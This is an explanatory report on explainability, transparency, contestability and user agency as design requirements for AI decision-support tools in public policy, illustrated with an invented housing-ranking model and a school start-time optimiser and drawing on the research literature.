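# Explainability, transparency and user agency as design requirements for AI decision-support tools in public policy

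## Decision-support tools in policy and the people they affect

A decision-support tool is software that gives a person predictions, options or arguments and leaves the decision to that person. Public bodies use such tools to compare policies, such as different school start times, and to handle individual cases, such as which families get housing first or which reports of child neglect need a visit today. Many of the newer tools rely on machine learning, a branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program derives its rules from past examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Governments, campaigners and researchers widely expect these tools to be transparent, explainable and open to human control. These are separate requirements, and the people with a stake in a decision do not all need the same one.

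A decision is automated when no official makes it, as when a program stops a benefit payment and the letter goes out before any official has opened the file. If the program flags the file and an official reads it and then decides what to do, the program has supported a decision. The difference sometimes matters in law. The EU's data protection regulation restricts decisions that rest "solely" on automatic processing, and Hoegberg notes in *Automated Decision Making in Public Policy* that lawyers have given that word a good deal of attention.

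In practice, the line between supporting a decision and making it is blurry. An official with many cases to clear may approve whatever the tool proposes, and campaigners writing in Computer Weekly fear that people will increasingly approve decisions superficially, without the time or training to disagree. Newham, a London borough with around 7,000 residents in temporary accommodation, has built a prototype for allocating it. The council's head of AI told Jessel, in *The London borough using AI to solve temporary accommodation allocations*, that work which once took caseworkers over three hours now takes under three seconds. Whether such a tool remains decision support depends a good deal on how much of the time saved caseworkers spend checking its results.

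### Choosing a policy and deciding a case

Some tools help officials choose a policy. A simulation estimates what a proposed rule would do, such as which households would gain or lose from a new tax credit. An optimiser searches a large set of possible plans for the one that does best on a stated measure. A deliberation assistant analyses what people have said in a consultation. The OECD (2025) describes platforms that sort public opinions into clusters and look for statements that people agree on.

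Other tools advise on single cases. A risk score estimates how likely an event is for one person or household. An eligibility assistant compares someone's circumstances with a programme's rules and shows the official what that person could claim. *Static Algorithm, Evolving Epidemic* (2025) lists recidivism, child welfare, job placement and housing among the areas where local governments have introduced such systems. *Better Together?* (2025), a randomised trial in child protection, found that child hospitalisations for injuries fell by 21 percent when workers had an algorithm's support.

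Tools that help governments choose policies seem to be the less common kind. Of the 200 government projects in the OECD's *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI*, nearly half aim to improve decisions, sense-making or forecasting, but comparatively few support policymaking itself. The OECD warns against generalising from this sample, though it found a similar pattern in an earlier survey of governments.

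The two uses affect people very differently. A new school timetable applies to everyone at once, and a school board can debate it in public for months. A risk score concerns one household, often takes minutes to produce, and may be something that household never learns about. But tools for individual cases also contain policy choices, because somebody decided what the score measures and how high it must be to prompt action, usually long before the first caseworker saw it.

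### A city that ranks households for housing

In a hypothetical city, 1,000 households need a home and the housing department has 150 to offer this year. The department ranks the households with a model, a calculation that turns facts about a case into an estimate. These facts are called features, and this model uses four: months without a home, emergency hospital visits in the past year, number of children, and whether anyone in the household has a disability. The model gives each household a score from 0 to 100, the estimated chance that it will still be homeless in a year if nobody helps. Households with the highest scores get homes first. This year the homes run out at a score of 72, so 72 is the cut-off, and a household with a score of 64 gets nothing. A caseworker may move a household up the list by recording a reason.

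Models in use range from sums on paper to programs too complex to follow by eye. In Los Angeles, caseworkers have used a survey whose points add up to a score between 0 and 17. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025) describes how a score of 8 or more gave a person priority for permanent supportive housing, which is an affordable home with a caseworker's help. The survey is close to an interpretable model, meaning one whose calculation a person can follow directly. Though easy to follow, it was flawed, because it did not measure vulnerability accurately and White clients tended to score higher than others. Los Angeles County also has a predictive model for preventing homelessness. According to County News, it combines records from six county departments, including data on jail, hospital and food-benefit use, with an index of how deprived a person's area is.

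A cut-off depends on supply as well as need. The *San Francisco Coordinated Entry Prioritization Memo* (San Francisco Department of Homelessness and Supportive Housing, 2026) shows that the score a family needed to join the queue for permanent supportive housing rose from 105 points out of 160 in March 2025 to 115 by June. A family with 110 points would have met the cut-off in March but not in June, although the scoring had not changed.

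Ranking is also only one way to use a score. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, compare strict ranking with a system of weights that gives each group a fixed share of the available resources. Suppose the invented city reserved 40 percent of its homes for the 300 households with young children. Those households would share 60 homes, and the other 700 would share 90. If the city drew lots within each group, a household with young children would have a 20 percent chance of getting a home, and any other household would have a chance of about 13 percent. Under strict ranking, every household above the cut-off would get a home and those below it would get none. Moon and Guha show that under ranking the relative gap between social groups can grow without limit as homes become scarcer, even when officials treat everyone in the same category alike.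 A more accurate model would not by itself remove that gap, because the allocation rule causes it.

### A school district that sets start times

The second invented example is a district with ten schools, each of which can start at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30, giving 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible schedules. The district's size comes from a test problem in *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026), which simplifies a real problem from San Francisco, where officials used an optimiser to help reset the hours of 133 schools. Staggered starts save money by letting one bus serve several schools, but they also disrupt the routines families have built around existing hours.

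An optimiser needs an objective function, the quantity that it is to make as large or as small as possible. The district might use

total = yearly bus cost + *w* × average change in start time, in minutes

and look for the lowest total. The weight *w* is a price in dollars for one minute of disruption. Say schedule A costs $4.0 million and shifts the average pupil by 35 minutes, while schedule B costs $4.6 million and shifts the average pupil by 10. At $10,000 a minute, A comes to $4.35 million and B to $4.7 million, so the optimiser proposes A. At $40,000 a minute the totals are $5.4 million and $5.0 million, and it proposes B. The two change places at $24,000. No calculation can tell the district what a minute of family disruption is worth; that is a judgement, and parents and the transport office will probably make it differently.

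A parent is more likely to say that the little ones should not start before half past eight than to express that wish as a weight. A large language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text that can reply in text, can turn the parent's sentence into a constraint, run the optimiser and describe the result in ordinary words. Drossman and colleagues tested this in nearly 3,500 simulated conversations. The tool found the best schedule for its user 65 percent of the time over a whole conversation, and 17 percent of the time after a single exchange. However, language models also played the users, each with preferences fixed in advance. Real principals often find out what they want only when they see a proposal, so the figures are better evidence that back-and-forth helps than of how well the tool would perform in an actual district.

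### Who has a stake

A stakeholder is anyone who uses, commissions, audits, pays for or is affected by the tool. The main roles in the two examples are as follows.

| Role | Housing list | School start times |
|---|---|---|
| Official who uses the tool | Caseworker | Planner in the transport office, school principal |
| Body that commissions it | City housing department | School district |
| Affected person | Household on the list | Pupil, parent, teacher, bus driver |
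| Auditor or court | City auditor, judge hearing an appeal | State auditor, judge |
| Elected body and public | City council, voters | School board, voters |

Researchers have drawn up several such lists, mostly to ask who needs which explanation. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) lists four audiences: data science teams, the human operator, affected people together with the organisations that represent them, and the regulator, judge or auditor. In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) list six roles. They separate the operator, who works the system, from the executor, who makes the decision, and they add the data-subject, whose records were used to build the model. In the housing example, the data-subject would be a family that doesn't know its file from years ago is still in use.

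Neither list includes the council or the voters. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) offers a reason to include them. It treats officials as agents who exercise authority delegated by the public, within limits set by law. On that view, the caseworker and the housing department are both accountable to people who will never see the tool's screen.

One person can hold several of these roles. In Tomsett and colleagues' scheme, a judge who consults a risk score before granting bail is both operator and executor, and on appeal the defendant's lawyers become examiners of the same system. The researchers could not agree whether the doctor or the patient was the executor for a medical tool. A principal in the school district may use the optimiser, have a child at one of the ten schools and vote for the school board. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) argues that most schemes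 allow for such overlaps but still treat the roles as fixed. So it is safer to ask what someone is trying to do at a given moment than to infer their needs from their job title.

### Five notions to keep apart

*Explainable AI* (2019), a policy briefing from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, notes that the terms for what these people want are used inconsistently. "Interpretability", for example, can mean a property of the model or, for Tomsett and colleagues, something a person gains from an explanation. The examples help to distinguish five notions.

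Transparency means making facts about a tool and its use available to a particular audience in a form that audience can use. The city is transparent to its voters if it publishes the four features, the cut-off and the number of times caseworkers did not follow the ranking.

Explainability is a tool's capacity to explain why it produced an output in terms the recipient can understand. The household with 64 points wants to know that it fell below 72 because it had been without a home for only a short time, and publishing the entire program would not make that reason clear. Even when a score is simple, the reason for it may not reach anyone. The Los Angeles Times (2023) reported on a woman who had scored too low on the city's survey and kept asking her case manager for an explanation, but she said he "didn't know."

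User agency is a person's ability to form an aim, act on it through the tool and change the outcome accordingly. A principal who can rule out a 7:50 start for one school and see what the remaining schedules cost has some agency. So does the caseworker who can move a household up the list, but the household has none because it does not use the tool.

The household may have contestability, the ability to challenge an output or the rule behind it and have the result changed if the challenge is sound. It might show that the city's records omit a hospital visit, or object to the choice of features. One San Francisco mother told The Frisc that the questionnaire covered her health and her husband's but not that of her children, one of whom was seriously ill. In that city, a case manager, clinician or service provider can ask for a review of a household's status, but the household cannot.

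Alignment is how well a tool's objective matches what the people it should serve want or value. If the district sets *w* to zero, its optimiser will minimise only bus costs. Even if the district published that fact and explained every schedule perfectly, the tool would still be misaligned with what most parents care about.

### From aspiration to requirement

Transparency and explainability have broad support in principle. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) cites a 2019 survey in which 73 of 84 prominent AI strategy documents mentioned at least one of them. But a promise to be transparent is an aspiration, because no tool could clearly fail to meet it. A design requirement is a standard that the commissioning body sets before anyone builds the tool and that the finished tool can fail.

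Köhl and colleagues (2019) proposed a template for explainability requirements in software engineering, which *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) repeats. It states that a system must be explainable for a target group, in a context, with respect to some aspect of the thing that needs explaining. The template makes writers specify details they could omit by just writing "explainable", but it doesn't include a test of whether the system meets the requirement. *From Quality Properties to Practice* (Obaidi, Droste and colleagues, 2026) calls a requirement verifiable if objective criteria or tests exist to determine whether a system meets it. It tells writers to drop words like "user-friendly" and to state the actor, the trigger, the system's behaviour and the expected outcome. One of the weakest requirements in the study asked for explanations that would make a mathematics app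 "easier to understand". It did not specify which parts of the app were hard, when the explanations should appear or how anyone would check whether the requirement was met.

The invented city, for example, could require the caseworker's screen to list the two features that most lowered a household's score whenever that score falls below the cut-off. In a trial before launch, at least 18 of 20 caseworkers would have to correctly tell the household what those features were, or the city would not accept the tool. The city could also set testable requirements for agency and contestability. It could require that a caseworker who corrects a wrong entry sees the new score within a minute, or that a household that wins its appeal regains its place on the list within ten days.

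Requirements for explainability, transparency and user agency are easier to meet if they are set before a tool is built, because they constrain how engineers design it. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) requires, among other things, a dedicated way to produce the information that an explanation needs. This is hard to add to a finished product. A city that has already bought a model too complex to follow must find a separate way to work out which features lowered a score. If the software never stored the data used to calculate each score, nobody can correct that data on appeal.

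A well-worded requirement can still be the wrong one. The 20 practitioners whom Obaidi and colleagues surveyed rated correctness among the most important qualities of a requirement, but the researchers left it out of their guideline because nobody can judge from the text alone whether a requirement answers a real need. Asking people only partly solves this problem. Most will say yes if offered an explanation, because the drawbacks do not occur to them at the time.

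## The arguments for requiring explanations

People's desire for an explanation does not show that a public body owes them one. The four main arguments for such a duty are based on people's need to speak up for themselves, the public's claim to be given reasons, accountability, and the quality of decisions.

The housing department in the invented city could give three kinds of explanation. It could explain a single output, such as why one household scored 64. It could explain the rule, meaning how the four features make up a score and how the cut-off turns scores into offers. Or it could explain why it ranks households with a predictive model at all. Someone who accepts one of the four arguments may have no reason to demand all three kinds of explanation.

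### Speaking up for oneself

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, starts from what she calls informed self-advocacy. This is a person's ability to have a say in an institution's rules, to plan around them and to get mistakes put right. Her argument has four premises:

1. People have a weighty interest in self-advocacy wherever an institution has power over them and they cannot avoid dealing with it.
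2. Opaque rules and tools threaten that interest.
3. Explanations protect it better than the alternatives do.
4. They do so at a cost that nobody could reasonably refuse to accept.

On her account, anything that meets these conditions is a right.

The interest in planning looks weaker for a housing list than for a loan. A loan applicant who learns that debt counted against her can pay some of it off, which also benefits the bank. A household that learns how the housing score works can raise its score by staying homeless longer or going to hospital more often, which nobody wants. Vredenburgh's answer to this kind of gaming is to tell people what causes the outcome the institution cares about, so that they work on the cause rather than the measure. That suits a bank looking for people who will repay, but it does not help a city trying to identify households in need. Still, a household that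 knows it is well short of the cut-off can plan in another way, perhaps by taking a room with relatives instead of waiting. It also has as strong an interest as any borrower in correcting its file, for example by having a missing hospital visit added.

Vredenburgh acknowledges that officials were opaque long before they had software, and she applies her argument to paper bureaucracies too. One of her software examples is a model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to identify poor teachers. It was complex and its details were secret, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why.

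One objection to the third premise is that evidence of unfairness would do just as well as an explanation. Kyle Behm, an American who applied for a series of low-skilled jobs, never learned why every employer rejected him. But a friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test, and his father, a retired lawyer, used that evidence to complain to the federal agency that handles job discrimination. Vredenburgh replies that most people in Behm's position would not have known that they had a case. An applicant who hears that her credit score counted against her probably doesn't know what employers take it to indicate, or whether they are right, so she also needs to know why it counts.

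The objection about cost is that a short, general explanation is cheap but may be too vague to use, while one tailored to each person would be too expensive. Vredenburgh proposes explaining the general rules and providing free experts to help people apply them. She points to Australia, where the government used an algorithm to look for welfare overpayments. The algorithm spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year's fortnights. Someone who earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, and so to have claimed too much while out of work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct their debts without knowing anything more about how the algorithm had handled their own case.

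Cordasco and Véliz (*Journal of Business Ethics*, 2026) think the drawback is greater than this. For self-advocacy, an explanation has to be true and independently checkable. They argue that these two demands conflict with accuracy in open-ended decisions, where the decision-maker, whether a person or an AI system, has to discover the criteria along the way. Choosing the head of a hospital might be such a decision. The housing list is less open-ended because the city decided in advance what the score estimates, though it used the data to set the weight of each feature.

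Another objection to explaining single outputs is political. A counterfactual explanation identifies a change in the facts that would have changed the result. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk imagines a child protection tool that gives parents such explanations as advice, from keeping their appointments to moving house. The parents learn how to keep their child, but they can't judge whether the advice makes sense and can hardly refuse it, so the state gains power over how they live.

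The self-advocacy argument mainly supports explaining the rule and showing people the data held about them. In the invented city, a household that knows the four features the model uses and sees its own file can spot the missing hospital visit. If the model used several hundred features, the household would hardly know which to check, and would also need an explanation of its own score.

### Reasons that citizens could assess

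To have a say in the rules, people also need to know why an institution chose them. When a US agency proposes a regulation, it publishes the need for the change and its reasons before it asks for comments. According to the argument from public justification, any body that uses the state's power must justify that use to the people subject to it. Because those people disagree about values, the justification must rest on reasons they could all accept. A housing department that ranks households with a model is using the state's power, so it owes them reasons of that kind for the model. Reuben Binns published a version of the argument in 2018. In Pamuk's summary, it requires officials to justify algorithmic systems by values that nobody can reasonably reject.

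Pamuk doubts that any reason could meet this standard among real citizens, so the theory has to rely on imagined, more reasonable ones, while the actual public receives justifications instead of contesting them. She prefers a looser standard, under which officials defend their choices openly, on partisan grounds if they like, and the public can question and punish them. A council that put the long-term homeless ahead of families with children would not persuade everyone, but voters would know what it had chosen. However, Binns's stricter standard rules out a ranking that most voters support because it harms a group they dislike, whereas Pamuk's leaves that largely to politics and the courts.

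Another objection is that a model's patterns may make no sense to anyone. If a parent's postcode or shopping habits predict harm to a child, citing them explains the prediction without making the decision seem right. Some legal scholars conclude that officials need not show an intuitive link between the facts and the result. Pamuk agrees that the link may be impossible to supply, but she would have officials justify what the tool maximises, how well its developers trained it to do that, and how it affects different groups.

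Pamuk's best example comes from 2020, when the pandemic had cancelled A-levels, the British exams that decide university places. Grades were set instead by an algorithm, a fixed formula with no machine learning, which used each school's past results and teachers' rankings of their pupils. Almost 40 percent of pupils got lower grades than they expected, and good pupils at large state schools lost most. Telling one of these pupils what would have raised her grade would not have shown her this pattern. The government did explain that it aimed to limit grade inflation and keep to past averages, and Pamuk credits this with letting the public trace the pattern to particular choices. After protests, the head of the exams regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant left their posts, although according to Pamuk the algorithm had broken no law. However, the pattern was probably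 much easier to see because every pupil in the country got a grade on the same day, whereas households on a housing list do not all get their decisions at once.

Public justification supports explaining the choice to use a tool and the main choices within the rule, but gives little support to explaining one household's score. Writing about European data protection law in *Explanation < Justification*, Gillis and Simons argue for settling who must justify what to whom before asking what kind of explanation that requires. For tools that nobody can understand, *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* focuses on explanation when an agency makes its rules.

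### Answering for decisions

The argument from accountability is that somebody must answer for a public decision and face consequences if it was wrong. To judge whether it was wrong, a court, auditor or council has to examine how the city made it. If a tool produces only a score, they have nothing to examine, so the city must be able to explain the score.

Critics reply that an auditor can examine results instead. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, attributes this view to Krishnan, who holds that the distribution of outcomes is enough to reveal bias. Suppose people born abroad head 400 of the city's 1,000 households, and 48 of these get a home, while 102 of the other 600 do. The rates are 12 and 17 percent, a ratio of about 71 percent. An auditor could calculate this ratio without knowing anything about the model, and US regulators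 treat a ratio below 80 percent as a warning sign in hiring.

But the auditor would not yet know whether the gap was unfair. The households headed by people born abroad may have been homeless for less time, or the model may be responding to the fact that they avoid hospitals for fear of the bill. To tell these explanations apart, the auditor needs to know what the model responds to. In American discrimination law, as Vredenburgh describes it, a troubling pattern similarly comes to light first, and the employer must then justify the practice behind it.

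An official who chooses a tool that nobody understands can still be held responsible for it, and Buijsman notes that philosophers dispute whether opaque systems ever leave a real gap in responsibility. But if the city's head of housing answers only for buying the model, she has little reason to find out why it missed particular households, and the same mistakes may recur. Buijsman thinks explanations would help engineers fix such mistakes, but concedes that this may be partly wishful thinking, since often all they can do is retrain the model on different data. *Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data* also predicts that full disclosure would bring limited gains in answerability, because sophisticated algorithms are usually opaque even to people who can inspect them.

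The accountability argument is therefore strongest for explaining the rule and the choice to use the tool. It also supports explaining a single output when a judge or reviewer has to decide one case.

### Better decisions

The instrumental argument is that explanations improve decisions. Its premise is that officials are better at noticing a wrong output when they can see why the tool produced it. For example, a caseworker might see that a score of 64 was calculated from a file showing no hospital visits, remember that the mother was in hospital in March, and correct an error she could not have found from the score alone.

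Explanations may not improve caseworkers' decisions. A convincing reason may make a wrong score more persuasive, and a busy caseworker may not read it. Only experiments can settle this, and Buijsman reports that common kinds of explanation have so far made little or no difference, though some designed for a particular task have helped. This argument supports explanations only if they improve decisions. Even then, it supports explaining single outputs to the official before the decision and gives the household no claim to an explanation.

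### Human officials are opaque too

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that people demand more of algorithms than they have ever demanded of officials. Judges and loan officers give reasons, but much of their thinking is unconscious, and they are often mistaken about their own motives and make up respectable ones afterwards. The paper quotes the view that a human credit checker decides largely on the first few seconds, which gives a well-dressed applicant an advantage over an unshaven one. If a loan officer need only state the main factor briefly, Zerilli and colleagues see no reason to require an account of a model's inner workings.

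In three experiments, Bonezzi (2022) found that people demanded more transparency from algorithms than from human decision-makers. This is some evidence for the suspected double standard, but the double standard may still be justified.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill rejects the argument that because opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, it is a mistake to want it to be more transparent. Even if one grants the comparison, the conclusion is hard to accept, because the city could reasonably want more openness from both its caseworkers and its model. A household can also question a caseworker, and a colleague may see the case differently, while one model repeats the same error across the whole list. On the other hand, an analyst can rerun the model with a single fact changed, which nobody can do with a caseworker's mind, so it is often easier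 to demand more of the model. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh likewise defend a higher standard for algorithms in two kinds of situation.

Zerilli and his colleagues think there should be some kind of right to explanations, but they object to demands for a model's internal workings. None of the four arguments requires access to those workings, since a household can correct its file and a voter can judge the city's priorities without seeing the code.

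### An accurate tool without reasons

A harder objection comes from medicine. According to Buijsman, the philosopher Alex John London holds that accuracy should come before explanation wherever people understand the underlying causes poorly. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible because it seemed obvious that this would stop cancer from returning, until trials showed that it did not. If a hospital picks a less accurate system because doctors can understand it, some patients will go undiagnosed. Critics have called the preference for understandable systems a "lethal prejudice", but Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) dispute that charge in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*.

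The invented city could face the same choice if a company offered it an opaque model that draws on hundreds of records. Of the 1,000 households, 300 would still be homeless in a year without help. The opaque model's top 150 include 120 of these households, while the top 150 from the city's four-feature model include 105. If the city keeps the simple model so that it can give clear reasons, 15 more households will still be homeless in a year, and their places will go to households that would have found housing without help. Those 15 would have a serious complaint, and a better explanation would not make up for their loss.

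Such a trade-off may not arise. Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear tendency for more explainable models to be less accurate. He also points out that results depend on the person using the tool. In one experiment, people helped by a system that was 86 percent accurate got only about 54 percent of their answers right, slightly fewer than people working alone, because they mostly stuck to their own first answers. The opaque model's advantage of 15 well-placed homes a year could vanish if caseworkers overrode it at random. The simple model could also catch up if its explanations let enough families correct their records, but that would have to add at least 15 well-placed homes a year.

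The comparison with medicine is weakest on what a model should be accurate about. Doctors and patients mostly agree that the patient should get well, and a trial can show whether a treatment works. The city's model predicts who will remain homeless. Even if it does so very accurately, that may be the wrong prediction for a council that wants to house the people most likely to die on the street, or those whom a home would help most. The model is also harder to test, because the city never finds out how the 150 households it housed would have fared without housing.

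If the gap of 15 households held up under careful testing, there would be a strong case for the opaque model. The city could still publish what the model predicts, its reasons for choosing that aim, how the model performed in tests and which groups gained or lost. That would provide much of the public justification needed and some accountability, but the 850 rejected households would lack a reliable reason for their own scores. If the gap were only two or three households, the simple model would be the better choice, because untraceable errors in hundreds of records could easily outweigh the opaque model's advantage.

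Vredenburgh also accepts general explanations more readily when an institution distributes scarce benefits than when it imposes harms or handles things people are entitled to. By that standard, the city might use the opaque model to offer extra homes, but not to decide whom to evict.

### Explanations that mislead

Babic and Cohen (2024) argue that post-hoc explanations offer false reassurance. These explanations come from a separate method applied after training, and may not reflect what produced the score. The city therefore may not be able to avoid the choice by buying the opaque model and adding a post-hoc explanation.

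Suppose the opaque model gives low scores to families with few visits to county clinics. Newly homeless families also tend to have few visits, so the explanation method can reproduce most scores from the time a family has been homeless. A family is told that it scored low because it has not been homeless for long. It finds this fair and does not appeal, so it never mentions that it uses a clinic across the county line, whose records the city does not have. If the family had been given no reason, it would at least have been aware that it did not know why its score was low.

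Defenders reply that an approximation can still be useful. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the *Hastings Center Report*, argues that approximate explanations can improve users' understanding of how a system behaves, make teams of doctors and AI more accurate, and help doctors justify their decisions. In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli accepts that many explanations are not faithful to a network's calculations. He argues that they are often enough to judge whether a decision is justified, provided they track the system's behaviour and have roughly the form of ordinary reasons for action.

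How much this helps depends on who is using the explanation. An approximation that is right for most households is enough for a council that wants to know roughly which factors raise a score, but not for the family with the missing clinic records, which needs an accurate explanation of its own score. Babic and Cohen's objection therefore most weakens the arguments from self-advocacy and from accountability in individual cases. It hardly affects public justification, since officials, not an explanation method, provide the city's reasons for using the model.

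### Whether anyone has a right to an explanation

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that in most cases people have no such right. They consider a right to have a particular official decision explained, a right based on public reason, and a right to an explanation of a whole system of automated decisions. They argue that each is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to get what people want from it. They also find it arbitrary to demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable policies based on natural or social science.

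They may have in mind cases like the housing list. If the city sent every household a copy of its file and invited corrections, households would find many errors without anyone explaining a score. If the model is too complex to explain faithfully, the city could not honor a right to a faithful explanation. And a household that wants a home might gain more from a larger housing budget than from a letter about its ranking. Vredenburgh accepts part of this last point, writing that when few people can get something valuable, the best response is sometimes to deal with the scarcity.

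However, a household can confirm that its file is accurate and still be harmed by a bad rule, as Australians with irregular earnings were, so correcting files does not catch every error. Karlan and Kugelberg allow that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right to explanation. How rare they are is partly an empirical question, but it is hard to answer because people who never learn the reason for a decision seldom find out that it was wrong.

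A city can make explanations a design requirement without first settling whether people have a moral right to them. Public bodies impose many requirements that no one has a moral right to, because they are worth the money. Cordasco and Véliz deny that self-advocacy can ground a general right to explanation, but they think legality, fairness or trust can sometimes mean that a full explanation is owed.

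Robbins (2019) argues in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* that decisions need explaining, not the AI. Buijsman applies a similar idea to design. He would avoid tools whose output is nearly the decision itself, which leave a person only to check it, and use opaque systems in supporting roles where officials can explain the decision without mentioning the tool. The city could rank households by its four published features and use the opaque model only to flag files that probably lack a record. A caseworker would then look for the missing record, and the four features would still explain the household's score. But the model would still influence whose files got a second look, and a household whose file it didn't flag might never know.

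## What transparency discloses, and to whom

Telling households that the city uses a model is a thin kind of transparency, but without it they cannot ask why the model passed over their files. Transparency is a relation between a discloser, an object (the fact disclosed) and an audience, so calling a tool "transparent" means little until one knows who discloses what to whom. If the housing department gives its accuracy tests only to the city auditor, it is transparent about the model's performance to the auditor but not to the households on the list.

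The body people would think to ask does not always have the answer. The department knows the cut-off, but a vendor may hold the code. The hospitals know how they record emergency visits, and only the caseworkers know why they moved a household up the list.

### Seven things to disclose

| Object | What the invented city could disclose | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | A notice on the application form that a model ranks households | Households, voters |
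| Purpose | What the city hopes to achieve by ranking them | Households, council, voters |
| Data | Where the records come from, and each household's own file | Households, auditor |
| Objective | The outcome the model predicts: still being homeless in a year without help | Council, auditor |
| Model | The four features, their weights and the cut-off | Auditor, researchers, housing advocates |
| Tested performance | How often the model is wrong, and for which groups | Council, auditor, caseworkers |
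| Overrides | How often caseworkers depart from the ranking, and why | Council, auditor |

A model's purpose, meaning the reason the council bought it, is easy to confuse with its objective, meaning what it predicts. If the council bought the model to prevent deaths on the street but it predicts something else, a councillor can spot the mismatch only if the city discloses both the purpose and the objective.

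Purpose may also matter more to affected people than engineers expect. For *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people from a job agency and from an apartment complex where mainly retirees live. Each person could ask questions about one system, either an algorithm that predicts employment or a health wristband for elderly care, before deciding whether to adopt it. People who thought the system risky asked about the intentions behind it, while those who saw little risk asked how it worked. The sample is too small to show how common each concern is, but a city that prepares answers only to technical questions may not be able to answer the people who are most worried.

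Performance figures are more useful when they come with a description of the failures. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 professionals who had built or used AI or autonomous systems, and found that they needed to know how a system fails and misleads as much as how it works. Of the 150 households the four-feature model ranked highest, 45 would have found housing without help. A caseworker would learn more from knowing what those 45 had in common than from the number alone.

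The number of times caseworkers override the model's ranking shows how much it determines allocations in practice. If they override it three times in a year, the ranking in effect settles who gets housed, but if they do so 300 times, the model's tested accuracy reveals little about who gets a home. The council would want to know this number and could not work it out from the code.

### Open files that nobody can use

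A city could disclose all seven objects and still leave most people uninformed. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) draws on a distinction between nominal and effective transparency made by David Heald, who studies public finance. Transparency is nominal when a body only releases information, and effective when the audience can also understand and use it. If the city posts the model's code and 400 pages of technical notes on its website, it is nominally transparent to everyone but effectively transparent to perhaps a dozen researchers. A half-page notice listing the four features contains far less, but more households could use it. A body can also use nominal transparency to hide an awkward fact, by releasing so many documents that nobody finds it.

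Transparency is effective only if someone receives the information. Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, argue that algorithmic accountability requires a critical audience. Such an audience needs time and money. A tenants' association may need a statistician, and a council committee may need several meetings.

Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, object to the deeper assumption that anyone who can see a system knows how it works and can govern it. Several of their ten limits to the ideal of transparency would apply to the housing list. An analyst with the code can see how much a hospital visit adds to a score, but not that some families avoid hospitals because they fear the bill. If the city retrains the model every year, the published version will soon be out of date. Disclosure can also create false confidence in a system too complex for anyone to understand.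 Ananny and Crawford recommend looking across a system, at the relations among the people and things that make it up, as well as into it. For the housing list, that would include the hospitals' records, the vendor's contract and the caseworkers' habits.

Their argument counts against treating published code as enough, but it doesn't justify the city hiding the code, because an auditor who cannot see the system at all is even worse off.

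Murray-Rust and colleagues try to specify what would be enough. They call transparency meaningful when it meets three conditions:

- The public body can produce it, given its technology, skills, budget and legal limits.
- It connects with the lived experience of the people it is for, in terms they can follow.
- It gives them some possibility of action.

For most households, the posted code meets only the first condition. A letter with the household's own file and a phone number for reporting mistakes could meet all three. If the letter arrives after the year's homes have run out, it fails the third, which is one reason Murray-Rust and colleagues prefer disclosure close to the time of the decision.

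Whether a disclosure meets Murray-Rust and colleagues' conditions also depends on its audience. They note that a freedom of information request is too opaque a procedure for many individuals, but that a committed citizens' group can use one to get facts it cares about. The conditions come from a review of earlier research, not from a trial with residents. The third condition, that people can act on what is disclosed, is loose. Murray-Rust and colleagues count protest, complaint, opting out and damage to an organisation's reputation as ways to act, so a city could claim that almost any disclosure meets it. That claim would be harder to make if the city had to name the action, such as correcting an entry before the next round of offers.

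### Whom current practice serves

*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) suggests that information reaches its audiences unevenly. The survey covered generative AI in general, meaning systems such as chatbots that produce text or images, and did not ask about public decision tools. The 400 respondents, questioned between October 2025 and April 2026, were 250 end-users, 94 builders of AI products and 56 policymakers (including policy advisers). Only 28 percent of end-users said that current transparency practices reflect their needs very well, compared with 53 percent of builders and 49 percent of policymakers.

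Respondents rated the importance of 13 features, such as source citations, privacy policies and independent audits, and said whether a tool they used offered each one. Average importance was between 82 and 84 in every group, on a scale of 0 to 100. But end-users who gave a definite answer reported, on average, that 47 percent of the features were available, while builders reported 65 percent and policymakers 60 percent.

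The difference between nominal and effective transparency probably explains some of that gap. Two-thirds of end-users and 80 percent of builders said that privacy information was available, and Smith and colleagues suggest that builders are better at finding and interpreting this information. Only 29 percent of end-users knew of system cards, the documents in which AI companies describe their systems, compared with 73 percent of builders. However, the survey measured what people believed was available, and nobody checked the tools. The groups may also have had different tools in mind. The researchers recruited most of the policymakers through acquaintances, so that group may be unusually well informed.

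The end-users in this survey chose a chatbot, can see its answers and can stop using it. The households affected by the housing list do none of these things, so the gap may well be wider for public tools, but that is a guess.

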